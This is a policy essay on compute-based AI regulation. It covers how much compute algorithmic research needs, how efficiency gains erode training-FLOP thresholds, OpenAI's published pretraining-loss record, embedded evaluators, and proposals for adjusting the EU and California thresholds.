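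Even the newer experiments were cheap by the standards of a frontier developer. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10²¹ FLOP costs about $1,400, and the median 2024 project costs about $170,000. US export rules let a data center rent up to roughly 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a license. A company with that many could finish the median 2024 project in less than five days.

Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year. Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Both grew much faster than the computing speed a dollar could buy, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that take more than negligible compute will use 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett thinks caps around those levels might then slow progress. Those caps would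 still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

These trends describe how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Total compute rose with the hardware available to them, and people with plenty of chips have little reason to use less compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, or let the same chips run for longer. Barnett also expects them to shift toward innovations that take less compute to develop and work better in small models.

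### Failures, secrets and later tests

The catalog may understate how much compute research takes, because Barnett counted the experiments in published papers, which usually leave out ideas that failed. If researchers tried nine unsuccessful ideas for every one that worked, and each took 10²¹ FLOP, the success would have taken 10²² FLOP in total. Eight H100s could still do that in about 37 days, but the same tenfold increase would bring the median 2024 innovation to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take them about 12 years.

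Scher also counted only the computing power used in the paper that introduced each idea. Other researchers may have used much more to show that the idea worked in a large model. He cites AI developers who say that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly, so finding the good ones takes bigger tests.

The catalog leaves out everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. It also excludes improvements after pretraining, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Barnett suspected that these took less compute to develop, because post-training then used much less compute than pretraining, but he warned that this might change.

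The companies' budgets provide some evidence about their unpublished work. Epoch AI estimates that about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. It based this estimate on press reports and had to assume over how many years OpenAI spread its research costs.

That money would have paid for more than 25,000 projects the size of Barnett's median for 2024. Anthropic also spent heavily on R&D. Epoch AI estimates that its R&D compute cost $4.1 billion in 2025, compared with $2.7 billion for serving customers.

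Frontier developers find large-scale research worth paying for, since they would hardly spend billions of dollars this way if they thought a few H100s were enough. But the money also paid for synthetic training data and for models they never released, and Denain and Wu could not separate these from experiments on algorithms. We also can't infer from the budgets how much progress developers would still make if they lost most of their chips.

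### Innovations that are worth more at large scale

Barnett counted every innovation equally, although some matter far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to work out which innovations had produced the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient over that period.

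Researchers took a small Transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the individual changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the Transformer back to the older LSTM design, raised it by a factor of 7.9. Including published estimates for innovations the researchers hadn't tested, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

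The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and found that the gap between them widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, the Transformer's advantage would be a factor of 352.

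The other large gain came from the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which developers should increase training data in proportion to model size. At the 2023 budget, this contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else the team included contributed a factor of 2.6, so the total was 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, or roughly 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, the two big innovations account for 88 percent of the gain.

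This could explain why algorithmic progress has looked steady. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so an innovation that helps more at larger scales would have seemed to improve every year, even if nobody discovered anything new. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers would lose some of the benefit of existing algorithms and might overlook new ones that seem unimpressive in small tests.

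The Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the logarithmic gain, yet it was among the innovations in Barnett's catalog that took the least computing power to develop. Its advantage was visible in small models, so a team with few chips could discover it, though only developers with many chips could get the full benefit.

The Chinchilla work is a better example of a discovery that needed scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting relatively more compute into bigger models and less into data. Later work traced this mistake partly to the small size of the models they tested. The experiments in the Chinchilla paper took about 2,600 times as much compute as those in the Transformer paper. A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the Transformer research and blocked the Chinchilla research, at least as the researchers carried it out.

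The factor of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the model sizes tested. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. Researchers have also spent far less effort on making LSTMs work at large scale, and Gundlach's team acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap.

The MIT estimate for small models may also be too low, because the researchers did no experiments on data and assumed it had contributed at most a threefold gain. Patel and Han later measured a twelvefold gain from newer data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, though over a different period. If their result is right, people with modest amounts of compute have benefited more from recent progress than the MIT work suggests.

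*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past innovations favored large scale but offers another explanation. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of it. If a law kept them from scaling up, they might look for algorithms that work well in small models instead, as Barnett also expects. A cap would then slow research less than the historical record suggests.

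### How much a cut in compute slows research

Economists often treat research as a product of two inputs. A simple version for AI is

S = L^0.5 × E^0.5

where S is the speed of algorithmic progress, L is the amount of research labor and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent on E determines how much a cut matters. If a company keeps the same researchers and loses four fifths of its experimental compute, S falls by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2.

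The exponent of 0.5 matches Parrack's estimate of what a lead in chips is worth, but it could easily be wrong. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses an exponent of about two thirds, which would give a 2.9-fold slowdown.

Fully automated research would slow down more, because AI researchers run on chips too. A fivefold cut in compute would leave a fifth as many of them. Useful labor would fall by less than that, since researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If useful labor rises with the square root of their number, it would fall by a factor of 2.2, which would reduce S by a factor of 1.5. Having fewer experiments would reduce S by a further factor of 2.2, for a total of 3.3. One estimate rounds this up to 3.5, partly because experiments may matter more when labor is plentiful, which implies an exponent of 0.78 on total research compute.

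The same arithmetic roughly shows the effect of the proposed cap on research compute. In the example from Dean and Larsen, capabilities work, including the customer exchanges a company later trains on, falls from 66 to 20 percent of the company's compute, a cut by a factor of 3.3.

| Assumption | Exponent on compute | Slowdown from a fivefold cut | Slowdown from 66% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 0.5 | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |
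| Human researchers, higher estimate | 0.67 | 2.9 times | 2.2 times |
| Fully automated research | 0.78 | 3.5 times | 2.5 times |

A year's worth of algorithmic progress would therefore take about 22 months with human researchers and 30 months with automated ones. The models would improve even more slowly, because the same 20 percent must also be used to train them.

A slowdown of this size would be useful to anyone who wants more time, but it is far from a halt. Barnett asks how many past innovations would have fit under a cap, which doesn't measure the slowdown, because researchers might still be able to make every discovery on his list but take twice as long.

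### Whether compute is a bottleneck

The formula with fixed exponents assumes that a given percentage increase in labor always raises research output by the same percentage, however scarce compute becomes. Many people doubt this, because ten thousand brilliant researchers who shared one chip would spend most of their time waiting for it. Others expect that enough clever researchers would find ways around the shortage.

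Economists describe this with a more general formula:

S = [½E^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the one with exponents of 0.5.

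Suppose E and L both start at 1 and a law cuts E to 0.2. The effect depends on σ, and the choice of σ matters much more once AI has increased the supply of labor. The table assumes the cut does not affect labor.

| Labor and compute | Slowdown with today's labor | Slowdown with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| In between (σ = 1) | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
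| Complements (σ about 0.7) | 2.5 times | 4.2 times |

The three assumptions give similar answers with today's labor, but if labor is automated, they determine whether a compute cap hardly matters or becomes one of the strongest controls a government could have on research. A regulator who wants to slow recursive self-improvement therefore needs to know which assumption is right.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. On this reasoning, they estimated σ at 2.58.

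They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs. The price of an operation had fallen, but frontier models had grown so fast that a near-frontier experiment cost more every year. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

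Data from the same companies over the same years thus support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data include only 27 observations, one for each company and year. In one check that calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58, which indicates substitutes, to 0.89, which indicates complements.

The biggest weakness is in the figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would do no harm if the error stayed the same over time. But the second version depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company had the compute to run, and a constant ratio means this number never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu say this estimate could be badly wrong.

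In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson is more skeptical of the bottleneck. People who expect one often borrow a value of σ from other industries, such as the 0.7 estimated for American manufacturing. With equal weights on labor and compute, that value implies that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up algorithmic progress only about sixfold on today's chips. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could choose better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve all the software their company uses. AI researchers can also run the same test at a thousandth of the size, an option manufacturers don't have.

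He adds that estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI systems doing research would also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. One objection is that researchers need near-frontier experiments, which grow along with the frontier. Davidson responds that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the world's chips could run fewer and fewer of these experiments because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips.

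This is his best evidence against a strict bottleneck, but it isn't conclusive. The number of AI researchers also grew during those years, and so did the absolute amount of compute they had for smaller experiments. Either increase might have made up for the shortage of large experiments. If Gundlach's team is right, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from the growth in training runs.

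Davidson expects a compute bottleneck to matter little at first but possibly a great deal later, after AI has multiplied research labor many thousands of times. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were more inclined to expect a bottleneck. They considered a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They thought experiments would probably hold back this workforce, which would be effectively 900 times larger, although it could also learn much more from each experiment.

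Some forecasts assume that algorithmic progress depends strongly on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats growth in compute as the driver of that progress. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, it finds that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The result illustrates how much a compute slowdown could matter, but the estimated delay is only as credible as the assumption behind it.

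More recent work hasn't resolved the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor might replace human labor in research but leaves the role of experimental compute to future studies. METR's finding that AI probably accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that extra labor still helps a great deal, but we can't tell from it how much that labor would have achieved on a fixed number of chips.

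### What would settle it

The most direct test would be to vary how much compute researchers get and see what they discover. Companies already give some teams more chips than others, but they tend to favor the most promising projects, so simply comparing teams' results would overstate how much compute helps. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* therefore proposes assigning compute budgets at random, and it also proposes studying how improvements change with scale. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials too.

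AI agents would make such trials easier. A company could give copies of an agent the same research problem and randomly vary both the number of copies and the number of chips available for experiments. If 100 agents with 8 chips found improvements nearly as large as those found by 10 agents with 80 chips, labor would look like a good substitute for compute. If the 100 agents did little better than 10 agents with the same 8 chips, the number of chips would seem to be limiting their progress.

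The researchers would then have to test the discoveries in much larger models, because an experiment that measured only small-scale success would have the same weakness as Barnett's catalog. The large tests would cost far more than the agents' work, and only a few companies could afford them.

Companies could also learn a lot from their existing records by tracing every improvement in their latest model back through the experiments that led to it, including the failures and the large runs that confirmed it. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers about how much compute goes into work they never publish, and estimating how much each innovation was worth. A log like the one Dean and Larsen want for auditing would provide better figures than people's memories.

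Such records would show how much compute discoveries took when chips were plentiful. To learn what researchers could do with fewer chips, a company would have to limit some teams' supply for several months and compare their results with those of similar teams that kept their full supply. A voluntary cap at one frontier developer, monitored by outside evaluators, could provide that evidence before a legislature had to set a limit.

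## How efficiency gains weaken a threshold, and why unpublished gains are hardest to catch

As methods become more efficient, a model that would have crossed a training threshold last year may stay below it this year. How long a threshold remains useful depends on how fast methods improve, and the estimates collected in *The Closing Window* range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Why the estimates differ so much

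Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, because developers change their data, designs and model sizes all at once. Researchers have to separate the effects statistically. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) does this with the scaling law from the Chinchilla paper:

loss = e + a/P^α + b/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant e is the error that no amount of training removes, and researchers fit the other constants to data. The paper adds an efficiency term that grows each year, so a parameter or a token counts for more in a newer model. Compute is proportional to P × D, so if each parameter and each token counted for 1.7 times as much after a year, a developer could match the old loss with about a third of the compute.

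By this method, the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this result with two similar ones. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues, the MIT team that compared Transformers with LSTMs, got about threefold a year from the falling price of using open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

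The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one figure is a gain in predicting text, another is an insider's guess, and a third is a fall in running costs. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that the rate is about 4.5-fold on useful tasks such as autonomous software engineering, but somewhat below threefold when measured by loss alone. Developers had shifted effort toward reinforcement learning and better data, which may improve a model's work much more than its loss.

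The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), which estimates how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Followers should progress faster than leaders because they know the goal is achievable and can copy published methods or train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up progress is also the relevant rate for a regulator who worries that last year's most dangerous capability will soon be available below the threshold.

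However, the measurements are very noisy. A critic of the analysis noted that individual results ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, and that including Grok 4 produced figures in the billions. The critic would estimate one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for GPT, Claude or Gemini. When a model used a lot of compute for its capability, other models can easily match it with much less, and the saving looks like rapid progress. The 60-fold figure is a reason to take fast catch-up seriously, but it is too uncertain to write into law.

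Rates also depend on model size. Patel and Han measured a gain of about 44-fold in six years at 10¹⁹ FLOP, or only 1.9-fold a year. Larger models may have gained more, since some methods help mainly at large scale. Davidson thinks this distorts companies' own measurements very little, because they probably compare methods every few months. A company's training runs don't grow much in that time, so the company is unlikely to mistake much of the benefit of larger runs for a better algorithm. Outsiders who compare models ten years apart can make this mistake much more easily.

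### From a data center to eight chips

Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the amount that triggers California's SB 53. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the number of years until the same capability needs R times less compute is

years = ln(R) / ln(g)

The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so R is 10. For a much smaller developer, consider eight H100s running for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed:

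8 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 10²³ FLOP

Here R is 1,000.

| Gain per year | Basis for the rate | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²³ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Patel and Han's small models | 3.6 years | 11 years |
| 3 times | Low end of the published range | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 4.5 times | Guess for useful tasks | 1.5 years | 4.6 years |
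| 60 times | Catch-up estimate | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The owner of the eight chips would still need a year to train the model, so training would finish after 7.3 years at the threefold rate and 2.7 years at the 60-fold rate. A single H100 could train the model in a year once efficiency had risen another eightfold, which would take 1.9 more years at the slower rate or six months at the faster one. *The Closing Window* argues that governments probably couldn't regulate AI through compute at all if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

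This calculation mainly assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale. The methods that reduce a run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP may do much less for a run of 10²³. If efficiency improved threefold a year down to 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.9-fold a year below that, the eight chips could reach the capability after about 9.4 years rather than 6.3.

The 60-fold annual gain also may not last. Over three years it would compound to 216,000-fold, reducing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP to 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 33 hours' work for one H100. It seems implausible that the compute needed to match a model could fall that far in three years. The 60-fold rate may describe only the first months of catching up, when followers make the easiest efficiency gains.

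The calculation also assumes that the owner of the eight chips knows the best methods. If a frontier developer keeps a tenfold gain secret, everyone else needs ten times as much compute for the same result. Secrecy therefore delays the spread of a dangerous capability to small groups. But the company with the most chips can then achieve much more while staying below a threshold than officials would expect from published research.

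### Gains that add little to training compute

Models like o1 do better with extra reasoning time, which can take a great deal of computation. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it generates, or 2 × 10¹⁷ for a million tokens of reasoning. It could spend a million tokens on each of 50 million problems before reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, and none of this computation would count as training.

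Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, starting around the time developers began to scale up this kind of computation. Developers also started using more reinforcement learning and training models to produce long chains of reasoning, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate. On the measure that showed no acceleration, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions.

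*The Closing Window* notes that a model might need so much compute to become dangerous that only large, monitored clusters could supply it. That would help regulators for a while, but the compute needed to run models is falling too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

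Training on a stronger model's outputs is another way to stay below a threshold. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and a company then trains a new model with 10 billion parameters on them.

- Writing the solutions takes 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Training the new model takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

The total is less than 5 percent of the EU's threshold, even under its broad definition, which counts the generation of artificial data. The larger model may have taken 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but that compute doesn't count toward the smaller one. If it did, almost every startup that trained on a frontier model's answers would cross the threshold, including one that built a harmless homework helper.

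The smaller model would not learn everything the larger one can do, but a company that needs only some of the larger model's skills, such as programming, might get most of the benefit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check whether someone has used distillation to get around a threshold.

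### What OpenAI's record revealed

Outsiders rarely learn how quickly a company's methods are improving. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount when its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate." A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate," then does the same for every token in a long text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better.

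OpenAI tested its models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37 percent at a loss of 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76.

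Most of the improvement came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a developer would reach that range in about five or six months at the new rate, or roughly three years at the old one.

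OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts that it is an artifact, but mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later acceleration look too large. It wouldn't explain why loss has fallen so steeply since February, unless OpenAI changed the tokens again.

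OpenAI did not have to publish these numbers, and Pachocki writes that the company hesitated because competitors could learn from them where it stands. Outsiders could test the models OpenAI released during 2026, but they learned about the acceleration in pretraining about nine months after it began. The record also includes an internal model that performs better than anything the company has released.

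### How much of the acceleration came from algorithms

A lower loss can come from better methods, more compute or both. Suppose loss falls by 3.4 percent each time effective compute doubles. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would then require about 37 times as much effective compute. Better methods would account for all of that increase if OpenAI had used the same number of operations for both models, but only a factor of 3.7 if it had used ten times as many for the newer one.

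OpenAI's record plots loss against dates, so outsiders cannot tell which of these cases applies. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would answer much of the question, because any fall in loss for the same FLOP must come from better methods or data.

OpenAI could have trained with more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending triples each year. Final training runs took only about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024, so it could have made a run several times larger by moving chips from other research.

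The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks the history of OpenAI's training runs explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI president Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used the extra compute it had accumulated. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it the explanation others have to beat.

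Some evidence suggests that efficiency played a large part. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, speaking personally, says that much of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from compute efficiency rather than more compute. This could also fit gw's account if the two years of accumulated research included many efficiency gains. In that case, OpenAI has shown how the software overhang that worries Lifland could develop without any law causing it. Improvements accumulated while the published models showed little progress in pretraining, and then several took effect within months.

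METR's view that AI doing research caused most of Anthropic's acceleration has a similar problem. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning may simply have arrived later at Anthropic. This is a serious alternative explanation, and it would leave less of the acceleration to attribute to AI doing research.

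How quickly the pace changed matters more to a regulator than which explanation is right. A regulator who had updated a threshold in January 2026 using the previous three years of OpenAI's loss data would have expected very little progress in pretraining that year.

### How outsiders could find hidden gains

Regular tests of internal models would reveal many gains before release, especially if the tester also knew each model's training compute. If one model needed 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a certain score and its successor needed 3 × 10²⁵, officials could tell that the company's methods had become about 3.3 times as efficient, even if they didn't know what the company had changed.

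Officials would need more than one kind of test, though. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend in 2026, but two broad capability indexes did not. To explain the difference, METR hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the cause, officials who tracked only the indexes would have missed the change in pretraining, and tracking only loss would have missed most of the gains from reinforcement learning since 2024.

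A disclosure rule could require companies to report efficiency gains directly. Each year a company could train a few modest models with last year's methods and a few with this year's, then report how much compute each set needed to reach the same loss. The ratio would show how much the methods had improved without revealing them. The company should repeat the test at several model sizes so that officials could see whether the gain grew with scale. Davidson also wants companies to publish data on how their measurements depend on scale, because this affects how fast AI could improve itself.

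Even a ratio would be useful to competitors, so companies would probably resist publishing it. They could report it confidentially to a regulator, with a public version rounded to the nearest factor of two or three. A company might understate its gain by choosing unrepresentative models for the comparison, so someone with access to its experiments would have to check.

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

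Anthropic has gone further than this pledge requires. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says METR staff have started to receive access like an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners regulators place in large banks.

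Embedded evaluators could discover an efficiency gain that no outside test would show. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak to employees. An evaluator might hear that a small experiment had saved an unexpectedly large amount of compute months before the company used the method in a big run.

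The evaluators can't always publish what they find. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, including details of model architectures. An algorithmic gain may well count as such information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, so it could at least warn readers that something important was missing.

The dispute over METR's November finding shows how much secrecy can matter. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted quite well. METR could share almost none of the underlying data, so readers had to rely on its judgment about whether Anthropic had sped up gradually or jumped ahead.

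Other companies may not allow as much access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. An evaluator that depends on such money could find it hard to publish an unwelcome conclusion. Public funding, or a levy on all frontier developers, would be safer.

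Embedded evaluators are still the most promising way to detect unpublished gains at the largest companies. Six evaluators can't follow every experiment at Anthropic, but they could follow the few results that its researchers consider most important. To detect a discovery at a startup that has never agreed to admit evaluators, officials would have to depend on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and the other mechanisms on Scher's list.

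### Limits on loss

OpenAI's proposal offers a way to avoid updating a FLOP threshold. Pachocki suggests common limits based on loss and other measurements, which a company would promise not to cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a certain milestone. If better methods let the company reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the same limit would still apply.

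Kaplan, who responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. One drawback is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company at the limit would have a reason to do more with that method, which has safety problems of its own. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

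Comparisons between companies are also difficult, since loss depends on the test text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. OpenAI can't give its private code to every competitor, and if it did, someone might train on it. An outside body could keep a secret set of texts and convert the results to a common unit, such as loss per character. That seems practical for a handful of large developers, who could use it along with capability tests, but less so for everyone who trains a small model.

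### Lowering the threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the Commission to update the EU's threshold and lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons to update it. The European Parliament and member state governments then have at least three months to object. In three months, efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.3 at the threefold rate and 2.8 at the 60-fold rate, so the delay itself would do little harm unless progress were very fast.

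Deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that Article 51(3) contains no automatic formula for adjusting it, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. Developers keep building larger models, and a higher threshold would let officials concentrate on the leading ones. But if the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of capability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve, so a single threshold can't serve both aims.

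Lowering the threshold would soon affect much smaller developers. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. If the Commission divided the threshold by three each year, the cheapest run it covered would cost about $4.7 million after one year, $520,000 after three and $58,000 after five. University groups and small startups can afford the last two. For them, the evaluations, incident reports and security that the AI Act requires could easily cost more than the training.

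Many of these developers would also be building weaker models than the law was meant to cover. Suppose secret methods have made frontier companies 27 times as efficient, and the threshold is lowered to match, but a university group uses public methods that are only five times as efficient as before. A model the group trained at the new threshold would have less than a fifth of the effective compute that the original law was aimed at, yet the group would still bear the burden of regulation.

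A better rule would adjust the threshold for each large developer's own efficiency. A company whose methods were ten times as efficient as a public reference would have a threshold ten times lower, while a small developer that used only public methods would keep the reference threshold. The reference would still need updating as better methods became public. Companies would also have a reason to understate their efficiency, so the rule would depend on the same disclosures and evaluators that could reveal hidden gains. This adjustment would make SB 27's exemption for models of 10²⁵ FLOP or less easier to defend.

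For everyone else, a lower threshold is reasonable if crossing it triggers only a short registration or a standard test. Officials would learn who is training capable models, and a university group could manage the requirements. The threshold would stop being useful once dangerous models could be trained on a few chips, because the people who worried officials most would be unlikely to register.
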